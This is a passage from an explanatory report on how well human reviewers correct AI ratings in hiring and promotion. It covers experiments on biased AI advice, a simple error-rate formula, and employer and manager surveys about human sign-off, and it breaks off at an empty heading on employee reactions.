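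Recruiters with higher exception rates hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation (roughly 10 percentage points) above the average was associated with about 6% less time in the job, after the researchers accounted for location, local labour markets and the mix of applicants.

Applicants whom recruiters hired as exceptions tended to leave sooner than the higher-rated applicants they were chosen over. The researchers compared the two groups by following applicants whom a recruiter passed over one month and the company hired later. Greens passed over for yellows stayed about 4% longer than those yellows, though this estimate is imprecise. Greens and yellows passed over for reds stayed roughly 14% and 12% longer than those reds. If recruiters had been spotting hidden strengths, for example in an impressive interview, the exceptions should have stayed longer than the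 people passed over.

Exceptions also did not seem to bring in faster workers who left early. The researchers had data on output per hour for about a quarter of all hires, and it showed no sign of improving with the exception rate.

The study did not randomly assign who could overrule the test. The data also do not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be yellow applicants who were hired after a green applicant turned the job down. The results held when the analysis was limited to cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely.

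The setting limits the comparison with Ruth more than the statistics do. These recruiters met strangers briefly and generally did not supervise them afterwards, while Ruth's manager has watched her work for years. Hoffman and colleagues say that private knowledge may be more valuable in skilled and complex jobs, and cite research that found managers' discretion over performance management useful in a high-skilled service profession. The test also had a record of predicting performance in the job, so overruling it at random would usually do harm. Overruling a score that predicts nothing would not make decisions less accurate.

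### AI scores for leadership exercises

AI systems can combine scores and also produce them from text or behaviour. Developers often train these systems to match human judges. In *Predicting and explaining assessment center judgments*, for instance, Grunenberg, Stachl and colleagues used machine learning to predict how human assessors judged people in role-play exercises. Such a model can imitate assessors very accurately without being any better than they are at predicting who will do well.

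Dolan (2026), in *Can an algorithm judge a future leader?*, reports that Pieter Bronkhorst and Jurgen Becker tried a broader approach with written exercises. Bronkhorst works at the University of the Western Cape and at Evalex Talent Solutions, an assessment firm, so he has a professional interest in the method. The pair used responses from 15,411 people who applied for leadership roles at 283 companies in 38 countries between 2012 and 2021. Each applicant responded to about 20 simulated business problems, writing about 2,200 words on average, for a total of about 33 million words.

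The researchers first used an algorithm, rather than a list of leadership skills, to find 38 themes from words and ideas that tended to occur together. Psychologists then named these themes as competencies, such as "strategic thinking" or "initiating action". Finally, experts labelled examples of each competency, and the model learned from these to recognise it in new answers.

In this last step the model reached a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.91. If 100 passages showed a competency, it would find 91 of them and wrongly flag about eight others. These figures measure how well the model recognises what experts see in a text, but not whether the competency matters in a job.

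The researchers tested the model's scores by having three assessors with more than 30 years of experience also score 1,168 new applicants from 52 organisations. The model's overall scores correlated with the assessors' at 0.63. Dolan describes this as meaningful agreement, but too low to treat the two sets of scores as interchangeable.

Suppose 40 employees apply for promotion and the employer shortlists the top eight. With a correlation of 0.63 between the model's scores and the assessors' scores, the two shortlists would have only about four names in common, if both sets of scores follow a bell-shaped curve. The correlation doesn't show which shortlist is better. Human assessors tend to bunch their scores around the middle of the scale, so some of the disagreement may come from them.

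Only later results can show how accurate a rating is. Bronkhorst and Becker included a real-world outcome in a further test with 80 leaders at an international manufacturer. Because these people already held leadership posts, they are closer to promotion candidates than outside applicants are, but the group is small. If the scores of 80 people had a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.09 to 0.49. A score would be nearly useless for choosing between two people at the lower figure, but better than most interviews and tests on their own at the upper one.

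The study's findings apply best to employers that give their staff the same kind of written exercise. They provide little evidence about skills inference, because every applicant answered a similar set of problems at similar length.

The accuracy figures for inferred skills from IBM and from Disansa and colleagues also measure agreement with experts, not how employees later performed.

An employer can test the accuracy of AI ratings and managers' ratings itself. Before a promotion round, it would save both sets of ratings and keep them from the people who will later judge the work. A year later, it would compare each set with results such as costs and completion dates. The comparison should include people who were not promoted. If it covers only those with high ratings, their scores will be similar, and even an accurate rating will seem to predict very little. The employer should also analyse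 results for different groups separately, because a system can be accurate on average but inaccurate for most of the people who work on site.

### When a reviewer makes ratings better or worse

A short formula shows how good a reviewer must be to correct more errors than they introduce. Take a rating that simply labels each employee ready or not ready for promotion, and let:

- e be the share of AI ratings that are wrong
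- h be the share of wrong ratings that the reviewer corrects
- f be the share of right ratings that the reviewer spoils

The share of wrong ratings after review is then e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f. The first term is the errors the reviewer leaves in place, and the second is the errors the reviewer adds.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 ratings are wrong, so the error rate e is 0.10. A reviewer who corrects 40% of the wrong ratings removes 40 errors. If the reviewer also changes 5% of the 900 right ratings, that adds 45 errors, and the error rate rises to 0.105. If the reviewer changes only 2% of the right ratings, that adds 18 errors, and the error rate falls to 0.078.

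Review reduces errors only if eh is greater than (1 − e)f, which means that h/f must be greater than (1 − e)/e. If 10% of ratings are wrong, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong rating as a right one. The reviewer in the example who made things worse could tell wrong ratings from right ones well, but was only eight times as likely to change a wrong one.

The more accurate the software, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. The table keeps h at 0.40:

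| Wrong before review | h/f must exceed | Wrong after review, f = 0.05 | Wrong after review, f = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 7.75% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 9 | 10.5% | 7.8% |
| 30% | 2.3 | 21.5% | 19.4% |

An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 employees are office staff, with 5% of their ratings wrong, and 200 are field staff like Ruth, with 30% wrong. That makes 40 errors among office staff and 60 among field staff, or 10% overall. If the reviewer with an f of 0.05 checks everyone, errors fall from 60 to 43 among field staff but rise from 40 to 62 among office staff, for a total of 105. If the same reviewer checks only the field staff, the total is 83.

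A real reviewer's h and f will vary between groups, and the reviewer may know field work better than office work or the reverse. Experiments that give people AI advice with known errors can measure both numbers, as can the planted cases described earlier. The value of e is harder to find because the employer has to know who was really ready. If the employer takes managers' opinions as the truth, it will count a manager who wrongly marks a woman down for potential as having corrected the software.

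The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. An employee wrongly labelled "not ready" may lose years of pay, while one wrongly labelled "ready" may struggle in a job that affects a whole team. An employer that cares more about one of these mistakes should calculate the rates for each separately, because a cautious reviewer can reduce wrong promotions while increasing the number of people like Ruth who are never promoted.

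## Experiments on whether reviewers correct wrong AI advice

In an experiment, researchers know in advance which advice is wrong or biased, so they can see how reviewers respond to it. Three experiments come close to personnel decisions, but in all three the reviewers judged strangers, mainly job applicants. None involved an appraisal, a promotion or a pay rise, or asked managers to check an AI rating of someone they supervise, so the evidence about current employees is indirect.

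### HR professionals with a fair or a biased system

The largest of the three studies comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. In the hiring version, the "job" was to add up sets of four numbers for five minutes. In the lending version, applicants received money and decided how much to pay back. The professionals then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. They knew only each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. HR professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had solved more sums.

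About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" system, which did not use gender or nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" system, which used both. The generic system strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Users could also see the bias on the screen, which showed a grade for each characteristic, such as two plus signs next to "male" and two minus signs next to "female".

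The professionals followed the biased system just as often as the fair one, and neither system had much influence on individual choices. Even when a system scored one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making* (2024) says they "largely ignored AI advice".

The biased advice nevertheless changed who got the job or the loan. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair system, and the biased system led them to discriminate against women and Italians.

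Advice that people mostly ignore can still skew their choices if it always favours the same group. Suppose professionals make 1,000 choices between a man and a woman, and without advice they pick the man 480 times. If a system recommends the man every time and changes only 50 of those choices, they pick him 530 times. An employer that looked at the override log would see reviewers rejecting nearly half of the system's recommendations, and might wrongly conclude that the system's bias could do no harm.

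The fair system did not reduce bias by nationality. German professionals said they preferred German applicants, Italian professionals said they preferred Italian ones, and personal preferences affected choices about as much with AI as without it.

In this experiment, correcting the advice could mean making decisions more accurate or less discriminatory. Most professionals would have earned significantly more by following either system every time. The biased system was more accurate, at 91% for hiring compared with 85% for the fair system, though both figures may be too high because Gaudeul and colleagues did not test the systems on separate data. Someone who wanted to avoid discrimination therefore had to give up some accuracy and some pay. A company puts its reviewers in the same position if it rewards them for business results and also expects them to prevent discrimination.

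The researchers later interviewed 13 of the participants, who saw themselves as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), which gives a fuller account, concludes that overseers often go along with an AI system's bias when it fits the organisation's norms. Interviews with 13 volunteers can't show how common this is. But if Ruth's company has always promoted people from head office, a reviewer there may see nothing odd when a system gives field staff low ratings.

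### Biased advice about equally qualified candidates

Reviewers followed AI advice much more closely in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington experiment with 528 US adults recruited online rather than from the HR profession. Participants received a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview.

Four of the five candidates were about equally qualified. Two were white men, and two were men from one other group, either Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was not qualified. Participants who did not choose him had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other, so even a slight preference for one group gave it a majority.

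The AI recommendations were simulations. Some were neutral and some recommended only one group. Others favoured white candidates as often as three real language models had done in the researchers' tests, or favoured the other group to the same degree. For the eight better-paid jobs, the results were:

| AI advice | Advice favouring white candidates | Choices favouring white candidates |
|---|---|---|
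| None | n/a | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Bias as in real language models | 74% | 75% |
| The same bias reversed | 26% | 25% |
| Only white candidates recommended | 100% | 90% |
| Only other candidates recommended | 0% | 9% |

When the advice was moderately biased, participants' choices matched it almost exactly. They resisted extreme advice only a little. Choices favoured white candidates 49% of the time without advice and 90% of the time with the most extreme advice. If everyone had followed that advice, the figure would have been 100%, so the actual increase was about four fifths of the possible increase. Participants resisted extreme advice slightly more for the eight low-paid jobs, where they departed from it about 15% of the time.

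In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Wilson said people accepted the AI's biases "unless bias is obvious". A moderate bias is hard to see in a few cases. If a system favours one group three times out of four, any single shortlist can look reasonable.

People also misjudged how much the advice had influenced them. Participants who called the recommendations poor in quality were still 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for the better-paid jobs when the AI recommended only non-white candidates. Those who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by 4% on average when extreme advice matched common racial stereotypes, but by 49.3% when it contradicted them. Although these comparisons were exploratory, they are a reason to doubt a manager who says she looked at the AI rating but didn't let it affect her decision.

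The four qualified candidates were so similar that following the advice did not mean hiring a worse person, and participants received the same fee whatever they chose. The experiment therefore shows that AI advice can decide a choice between similar candidates. It does not show that people would pass over a clearly better candidate because of the advice. Choices between similar candidates are common in promotion, where two people with similar records may compete for the last place on a shortlist.

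The researchers excluded the 345 of 2,300 trials in which participants chose the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended, so the figures describe people who were paying at least some attention. All the candidates were men, so the figures don't measure gender bias.

### Recruiters who knew how good their AI was

Reviewers may put in less effort if they believe the software is usually right. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a working paper by Dell'Acqua, presents a simple model of this. A candidate is either good or bad, and the AI's signal gives the probability P that the candidate is good. The reviewer gains 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. She can follow the signal or examine the file. In the model, examining the file always reveals the truth but reduces her gain by C, leaving her with 1 − C. It is worthwhile only when P lies between C and 1 − C, which means the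 chance that the AI is wrong is greater than C.

Suppose C is 0.20. If the AI has a 25% chance of being wrong in each case, the reviewer checks every file and makes no mistakes. If the chance falls to 15%, she stops checking and 15% of her decisions are wrong, so the better AI leads to worse decisions.

To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters, each with at least a year's experience. They reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job, judging only the applicants' mathematical ability. The applications used data from people who had taken an OECD skills test, so their true scores were known. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or one that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accurate judgments. The first 12 applications were for practice, and only the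 remaining 32 counted.

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent more time on each application than those with the 85% AI, and followed the advice less often. They were also more accurate, but the difference was statistically significant only on a measure that gave more weight to decisions they felt sure about. The share of correct decisions did not clearly differ between the two groups.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, a critique of the experiment, works out those shares from its regression results:

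| AI advice | AI alone | Recruiters with this advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 72.3% |
| Right about 75% of the time | 75% | 75.4% |
| Right about 85% of the time | 85% | 74.4% |

Recruiters with the weaker AI were about as accurate as the AI itself. Those with the better AI scored 74.4%, more than ten points below the 85% they could have scored by accepting every recommendation. They must have rejected at least about one in eight of its correct recommendations, and more if they corrected any of its mistakes.

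Recruiters with the stronger AI spent less time looking at the applications than recruiters with the weaker AI, but they still often overrode correct advice, so "falling asleep" is a misleading description of what went wrong. An override in the log shows that a reviewer disagreed with the software, but it doesn't show that she examined the case.

The experiment also doesn't fit the model very well. In the model, a reviewer who makes the effort always finds the right answer, but recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this assumption is a simplification and argues that the basic tension would remain without it. In the simple example above, however, better AI leads to worse decisions only if a careful check is more accurate than the AI. Nothing suggests that careful checks were more accurate in this experiment, because a CV reveals little about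 someone's mathematical ability.

Collins also points out that the two groups read different descriptions of their AI. Recruiters with the better AI read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the others read that theirs had performed "well" and made "some", so nobody can tell whether they reacted to the accuracy figure or to the wording. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would reappear if the experiment were repeated, but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort. That seems right. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that people check less when they hear that an AI is very good, but weak evidence that checking less makes their decisions worse.

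### People with AI compared with the better of the two alone

Gaube and colleagues cite Green and Chen's 2019 research outside HR, which used risk scores, as evidence that human oversight can itself introduce errors and bias.

The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. According to MIT Sloan (2024), combinations often fell short on decision tasks but showed more promise on creative ones.

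In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters with either imperfect AI did slightly better than recruiters without one, but those with the better AI did much worse than that AI alone. An employer can find out whether software helps its managers by comparing managers who use it with managers who don't. To find out whether managers improve the software's ratings, it has to compare the ratings before and after review.

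MIT Sloan reports that combinations of people and AI do better on tasks where people outperform AI alone. This is another reason to focus human review on employees like Ruth, whose managers have more information about their work than the software does.

The pooled studies date from January 2020 to June 2023, according to the abstract on The Living Library, a research digest. AI systems have improved a great deal since then. If they also get better at rating employees, managers will less often be the better judge, unless they have information that the system lacks.

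Gaube and colleagues (2026) distinguish three forms of effective oversight, each more demanding than the one before. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, a person recognises wrong outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person and the AI together do better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues tested for synergy, so a reviewer can fall short of that standard and still catch some serious errors. That may be enough for an employer that mainly wants to avoid a few disastrous ratings, but not for one that claims human review makes its ratings more accurate overall.

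The experiments by Wilson and by Gaudeul and their colleagues also test whether people take on the AI's bias as well as its mistakes. The Washington researchers say in Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that their results build on similar findings in medical diagnosis and in judging people's emotions.

### Why some reviewers follow AI and others ignore it

The three personnel experiments seem to contradict each other. Participants in Washington followed the AI almost completely, the European professionals mostly ignored it, and the recruiters followed it often but also rejected a good deal of correct advice. The experiments differed in several ways that could explain this:

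| | Gaudeul and colleagues | Wilson and colleagues | Dell'Acqua |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | HR and banking professionals | US adults recruited online | Freelance recruiters |
| Better pay for better choices | Yes | No | Yes |
| What they knew about the AI's faults | Whether it used gender and nationality | Nothing | How often it was wrong |
| Clearly better candidate | Often | No, among the four qualified | Yes |
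| Response to the advice | Mostly ignored it | Mostly followed it | Followed better AI more often |

The lack of a better candidate probably explains much of why participants in Washington followed the AI's suggestions. With four minutes to compare four similar résumés, they had little reason to reject a suggestion. The European professionals had just ranked the characteristics that mattered to them, and the researchers had shown them a summary of their preferences, so they had a view of their own to compare with the AI's.

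Expertise does not reliably make people more sceptical or more accurate. Hiring experience made no noticeable difference in the Washington study. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, more experienced recruiters did better than the others with the weaker AI but worse with the 85% accurate AI and the perfect one. They seem to have relied more on their own judgement however good the advice was. An experienced manager might correct a wrong rating of Ruth but, for the same reason, reject a correct rating of somebody else.

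Both the European professionals and the recruiters rejected advice that would have helped them, even though they could earn more by choosing well. Wilson and colleagues review earlier research that links trust in AI to personality, including recruiters' self-confidence, and finds that people are less likely to follow wrong advice when the task is easy. Noticing that the software has added up a score wrongly is much easier than noticing that it has underrated someone's leadership.

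People also follow advice selectively. Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals followed the biased system more often when its preferences matched their own, and overrode the fair system to favour the kind of applicant they preferred. Neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion describes this well. A manager who thinks site planners make poor executives may accept Ruth's rating of 2 but question the same rating for somebody he likes, and his average override rate would still look normal.

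### Which remedies improve correction

A remedy can help reviewers recognise wrong advice, or it can simply make them trust all advice less. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI ratings are wrong, and a company tries two different training courses for its reviewers:

| | Wrong ratings corrected | Right ratings spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No course | 20 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 98 |
| Course that makes reviewers distrust all ratings more | 30 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 115 |
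| Course that helps reviewers spot wrong ratings | 30 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 88 |

Counting only corrected errors would make the courses look equally good, even though one of them leaves the ratings worse than before. In the three experiments, no remedy clearly achieved the result in the last row.

Wilson and colleagues tested a possible remedy by having some participants take an implicit association test before screening the résumés and others take it afterwards. The test measures how quickly someone links racial groups with high or low status, and companies use similar tests in training on unconscious bias. Participants who took it first tended to make about 13% more choices that went against the stereotype. For example, in comparisons with Black and Hispanic candidates, they chose those candidates more often for the better-paid jobs.

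The evidence for this effect is weak. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the comparisons between individual groups was. The pattern also involved the status of the job rather than whether the AI was biased. The test may therefore have changed people's own preferences without making them better at resisting wrong advice. Reviewers who take a course on unconscious bias still need to be taught how the software fails.

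**Warnings about errors.** Gaudeul and colleagues warned users of the biased system that it could lead them to discriminate, but these users followed it as often as others followed the fair system. The warning clearly did not prevent the harm, but because everyone with the biased system received it, the experiment can't show whether they would have followed the system even more without it.

Telling people that an AI is less accurate can reduce their reliance on it without improving the result. Dell'Acqua's recruiters followed the 75% accurate AI less often than the 85% accurate one, but on Collins's figures their changes to the less accurate AI's advice did about as much harm as good. A general warning such as "this tool makes mistakes" gives reviewers a reason to distrust every rating, but they can at least tell which ratings to check from a more specific one, such as "this tool underrates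 people with fewer than ten documents".

**Explanations.** The European professionals could see how much each characteristic contributed to an applicant's grade, but the biased system still affected their choices. No group saw the advice without this explanation, so the explanation's effect is unknown. In the research that Wilson and colleagues review, some experiments found that explanations reduced people's reliance on wrong advice, while others found that the effect depended on the type of explanation. One experiment found explanations more valuable for difficult tasks.

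An explanation is probably most useful when it gives the reviewer something to check, such as the number of documents behind a rating. A message that "project management evidence" lowered Ruth's score gives her manager almost no information, though it may make the rating look more scientific.

**Practice and feedback.** Several of the professionals interviewed by Gaudeul and colleagues complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. Dell'Acqua's recruiters received this feedback on 12 practice applications, eight of which came with AI advice. Even so, those with the better AI still rejected many correct recommendations afterwards. The AI's effect on accuracy also hardly changed between the first and second half of the scored applications. A short practice session is evidently not enough, at least when the person has little independent information. Managers wait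 much longer for feedback, since it may take a year to find out whether a promotion succeeded.

**Judging before seeing the AI's advice.** None of the three experiments had participants judge a person before seeing the AI's advice about that person. They did include some practice without AI. The Washington participants first chose from a complete set of candidates, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters assessed four applications. The Washington participants still copied the AI's bias when they later saw its advice, so having judged other people independently is not much protection. Rating the same employee first could work better, but these experiments didn't test that.

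**Accountability to a third party.** The experiments did not test accountability to a third party either, since a bonus for accuracy is different from having to justify a decision to an outsider. The interviews suggest that it matters whom the reviewer answers to, because participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. If Ruth's manager answers only to a director who wants promotions settled quickly, accountability could discourage him from correcting her rating. Answering to an independent appeal panel might encourage it.

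**Showing uncertainty.** Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment knew the AI's overall accuracy but not how certain it was about each candidate. In his model, reviewers examine the cases where the signal is unclear, which supports showing them a confidence score. But if the software is confident about a wrong rating like Ruth's, the score gives her manager even less reason to question it.

The European researchers also recommend giving reviewers data on their own biases and asking them to justify overrides. Both ideas are reasonable, but their experiment did not test them.

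### What the experiments leave out

Managers often know things about an employee that the software doesn't, but Gaudeul and colleagues removed this advantage by giving the professionals and the AI systems the same six facts. This makes the comparison fair, but it can't show how well reviewers use their own knowledge. The other two experiments can't show this either, because participants had only written applications from people they had never met.

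Ruth's manager should be better at spotting wrong ratings of her than the participants were with strangers, because he knows her and they had only a résumé and four minutes. He also has motives that the participants lacked, such as wanting to keep her in his team or to avoid an argument with another candidate. The experiments don't show whether his knowledge outweighs these motives.

The experiments also took most participants an hour or less, and their choices had no lasting consequences for a colleague. A manager who rejects someone for promotion still has to work with her the next day, which could make him more careful or more generous. A manager may also see the same software every year and grow used to it, which participants could not do in a single session.

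An employer could test human review on its own staff. It might randomly assign managers to rate people either before or after seeing the AI rating, then use work simulations to find out which AI ratings were wrong. The main difficulty is getting a large enough sample. Suppose managers who see the AI rating first correct 40% of wrong ratings, and the employer hopes that having managers rate people first will raise this to 60%. It would need nearly 100 wrong ratings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference by the usual statistical standard. If one AI rating in ten is wrong, that means about 2,000 reviewed ratings in total, and more if each manager reviews several people, because the same manager's decisions tend to be similar.

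Few companies have that many candidates in a single promotion round. An employer could combine several rounds or work with other employers that use the same software. It could also begin with development ratings, because there are more of them and a mistake during the test would harm an employee less than a missed promotion would.

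## What employers, managers and employees report

In a large Singapore survey, most of the uses of AI in HR that employers reported still required a person to confirm the outcome. In a US survey, about one in five managers who use AI to manage their staff said they often let it decide without human input. The surveys covered different people and different questions, so both results may be accurate.

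### Employers in Singapore

The Singapore National Employers Federation (SNEF) polled 1,000 employers in June and July 2026 and published the results on 30 October. According to The Straits Times' *Nearly half of Singapore employers use AI for recruitment and hiring*, 655 of them reported nearly 3,000 uses of AI in HR, an average of between four and five each. A person has to confirm the outcome in 85% of these uses. SNEF wants the level of oversight to depend on how much is at stake.

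The 85% combines three arrangements that give the reviewer very different amounts of influence. The Business Times' *Nearly half of employers using AI in HR deploy it for recruitment* (2026) gives the breakdown:

| What the AI does | What the person does | Share of uses |
|---|---|---|
| Provides information | Decides | 14% |
| Recommends options | Decides | 36% |
| Makes a decision | Approves, rejects or overrides it | 35% |
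| Makes a decision | Nothing beforehand | 15% |

So in half of the uses, the software decides first. If Ruth's employer used the third arrangement, her manager might receive a finished promotion list that leaves her out, with a button to approve it. SNEF would count his approval as human confirmation, just as it would if he had made the decision himself and considered her rating among many other facts.

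Of the uses without prior sign-off, 73% are routine or high-volume processes, including résumé screening and skills assessments. The other 27% are about 120 of the nearly 3,000 uses in total. Among employers that use AI without prior review, 97% have named someone who can change or reverse its decisions, such as the head of HR or a supervisor.

According to CNA, SNEF said employers generally do not use AI where the consequences for employees are more significant. SNEF's own figures only partly support this. Employers use AI least for employee exits, at 15%, but 26% use it in deciding pay and 45% in managing performance, learning and internal moves. The Straits Times presents these as shares of all employers, but The Business Times gives the 45% as a share of employers that use AI in HR, which would make it about 30% of all employers.

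The 85% also covers every kind of HR use, so it is not the rate for promotions. It is a share of uses, not of decisions. Suppose a company uses AI in five ways, and a person signs off the results of four of them, each affecting a few dozen people a year. In the fifth, AI rates the skills of 2,000 employees every month without sign-off. The company would report human confirmation in 80% of its uses, although nearly all of its AI ratings take effect without it.

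Employers were describing their safeguards to their own federation a year before Singapore's Workplace Fairness Act is due to take effect, so they had some reason to describe how the procedure should work rather than how it works in practice. They were more candid about their worries, with 36% unsure when to trust AI over professional judgement and 31% mentioning a lack of training.

### Managers in the United States

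The one-in-five figure comes from Resume Builder's *Half of managers use AI to determine who gets promoted and fired*. The careers website commissioned an online survey of 1,342 full-time US managers with direct reports, and the polling platform Pollfish launched it on 24 June 2025. About 65% of the managers used AI at work, and 94% of those, or 61% of the whole sample, used it for decisions about their staff.

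Among managers who use AI to manage people, 5% said they let it make decisions without human input "all the time", 16% said "often" and 24% said "sometimes". The first two groups make up 21% of these managers, or about 13% of all managers in the survey.

| | SNEF | Resume Builder |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | Employers | Individual managers |
| What the percentage counts | Uses of AI in HR | Managers who use AI to manage staff |
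| Meaning of "no human" | No sign-off before the decision | AI decides without human input, often or all the time |
| Result | 15% | 21% |
| Sponsor | Employers' federation | Careers website |

The same appraisal could count as confirmed by a human in the survey of employers but not in the survey of managers. Suppose Ruth's employer requires managers to approve every appraisal. Her manager pastes his notes into ChatGPT, gets back a rating and submits it unchanged. The employer truthfully reports that a human signed off, while the manager, also truthfully, reports that AI decided the rating.

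Employers can't report AI use they don't know about, and managers' choice of tools makes such unreported use more likely. Asked which AI tool they relied on most, 53% of the AI-using managers named ChatGPT and 29% named Microsoft's Copilot. Law and the Workplace, which is written by employment lawyers, suggests that managers may be using AI for personnel decisions more than their employers realise.

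There are also reasons to think Resume Builder's figure is too high. Nearly all the managers said they would step in if they disagreed with an AI recommendation, and they would have to read it to disagree. Some may therefore have answered "without human input" when they meant that they usually accept the result. The sponsor also benefits from alarming headlines. The "half" in its title is about right, since 77% of the 61% is 47% of all managers, but "determine" could cover anything from checking the wording of a recommendation to letting the software choose.

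The two surveys took place a year apart in different countries, which may also explain some of the gap. *3 in 5 managers use AI to decide who gets laid off* (2026), a newer US survey by the website ResumeTemplates.com, suggests that the practice has not disappeared. In July 2026, the site polled 1,000 managers at companies with more than 500 employees, again through Pollfish. All of them used AI to help make decisions about their staff. The survey found that 43% had let AI make a layoff decision with no human review at least occasionally, and 17% did so often or always. It is unclear whether these are shares of all 1,000 managers or only of the 59% who use AI for layoffs.

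Among managers who were very confident in the software's layoff decisions, 80% let it decide unsupervised at least occasionally, compared with 14% of those who were not very confident. This fits Dell'Acqua's finding that recruiters spend less time on each case when they have a more accurate AI, but these managers had less basis for their confidence. Of the whole sample, 58% could not confirm that their company had tested the software for bias.

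Both US surveys found gaps in training. In 2025, 32% of managers who used AI to manage people had formal training in using it ethically, 43% had informal guidance and 24% had none. In the 2026 survey of larger companies, 38% had received no training or guidance. Neither survey measured whether the training covered how the software fails, which reviewers most need to know.

### What HR departments know

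HR specialists give a more cautious picture than line managers. For *The State of AI in HR 2026*, SHRM surveyed members of its research panel in December 2025. The report counts 1,908 HR professionals in its text but 1,722 in its method note. Of those surveyed, 39% said their HR function had adopted AI. The most common areas were recruiting (27%), HR technology (21%), learning and development (17%) and employee experience (14%). Talent management was among the areas with the fewest uses.

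Part of the gap between SHRM's 39% and Resume Builder's 61% is probably because SHRM's figure reflects official systems, while Resume Builder's includes managers' own chatbots. Only 49% of organisations that use AI or are about to try it have a policy on how staff may use it. SHRM gives no figure on who makes the final decision. In open-ended answers, HR professionals insisted that AI should support human judgement, but this shows only what they want. Fifty-six percent said they do not formally measure whether their AI investments succeed.

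*The AI Impact Report 2026* (2026), by the recruiting software company Avature, found that only 8% of HR and recruitment specialists trusted AI to make hiring decisions without human oversight. The sample was small, with just over 180 people, and the question was about hiring, not evaluating current employees. But 71% of managers surveyed by Resume Builder were confident that AI could make fair and unbiased decisions about employees. If both groups are typical, a survey of HR staff will miss the people most willing to let AI decide.

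The OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, has better data on managers. *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, its working paper of February 2025, reports a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The sample was representative, unlike those of the careers websites. The survey covered algorithmic management, which is the use of software, with or without AI, to do some of a manager's work, such as monitoring or evaluating staff.

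TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, reports in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025) that 90% of US firms used at least one algorithmic management tool, compared with an average of 79% in the European countries studied. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* adds that tools that evaluate employees were highly prevalent only in the United States. American results on AI appraisals may therefore be a poor guide to Europe or Japan.

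Managers in the OECD survey thought the tools often improved their decisions, but they also complained that accountability was unclear and that they could not easily follow the tools' logic. A manager who can't follow how the software reached a rating has little basis for judging whether it improved the decision. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment were also poor judges of how much AI had influenced them.

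### Behind the sign-off and the named person

A sign-off doesn't show that anyone examined a rating, and neither does naming a person with the power to intervene. In the weak version of Ruth's promotion round, the HR specialist approved the list after reading a few profiles, and the employer could still report human confirmation to SNEF.

The 97% figure has a similar weakness. Suppose software issues 1,000 skills ratings without human sign-off, 100 of them wrong, and the head of HR may reverse any of them. Six of the employees with wrong ratings find out and complain, and she corrects four. The other 96 wrong ratings stand, but the employer still counts among the 97%. If nobody complains, she may never reverse a rating.

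A survey could measure supervision more accurately by asking managers how many of the last 20 AI ratings they changed, and what evidence they consulted besides the rating. Their answers would still depend on memory, so recorded override rates are better evidence. Few employers seem to check how supervision works in practice. The Top Employers Institute, which certifies organisations for their people practices, found that 51% of certified organisations with an established ethical framework for AI evaluate how people and AI work together in practice, compared with 23% of those without one. IT-Online's *Mind the AI trust gap* (2026), which reports the research, notes that uncertified employers probably do worse.

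HiBob, a supplier of HR software, asked whether outcomes changed when people used AI to check managers' decisions, which is the reverse of human supervision of AI. *Workers Passed Over for Promotion Reconsidered After AI Use* (The Global Recruiter, 2026) reports that 57% of HR professionals who use AI this way said it had prompted them to reconsider someone initially passed over for promotion. It also reports that 73% had used AI information to challenge a manager's proposed decision, including 42% who did so because skills or potential had been overlooked.

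These are percentages of HR professionals, so a respondent who saw just one employee reconsidered in several years is counted. They also describe favourable changes, and a fair test would need to include employees for whom AI made the outcome worse. Software that has only a few documents about Ruth could just as easily lead HR to challenge a manager who wants to promote her.

### How employees react

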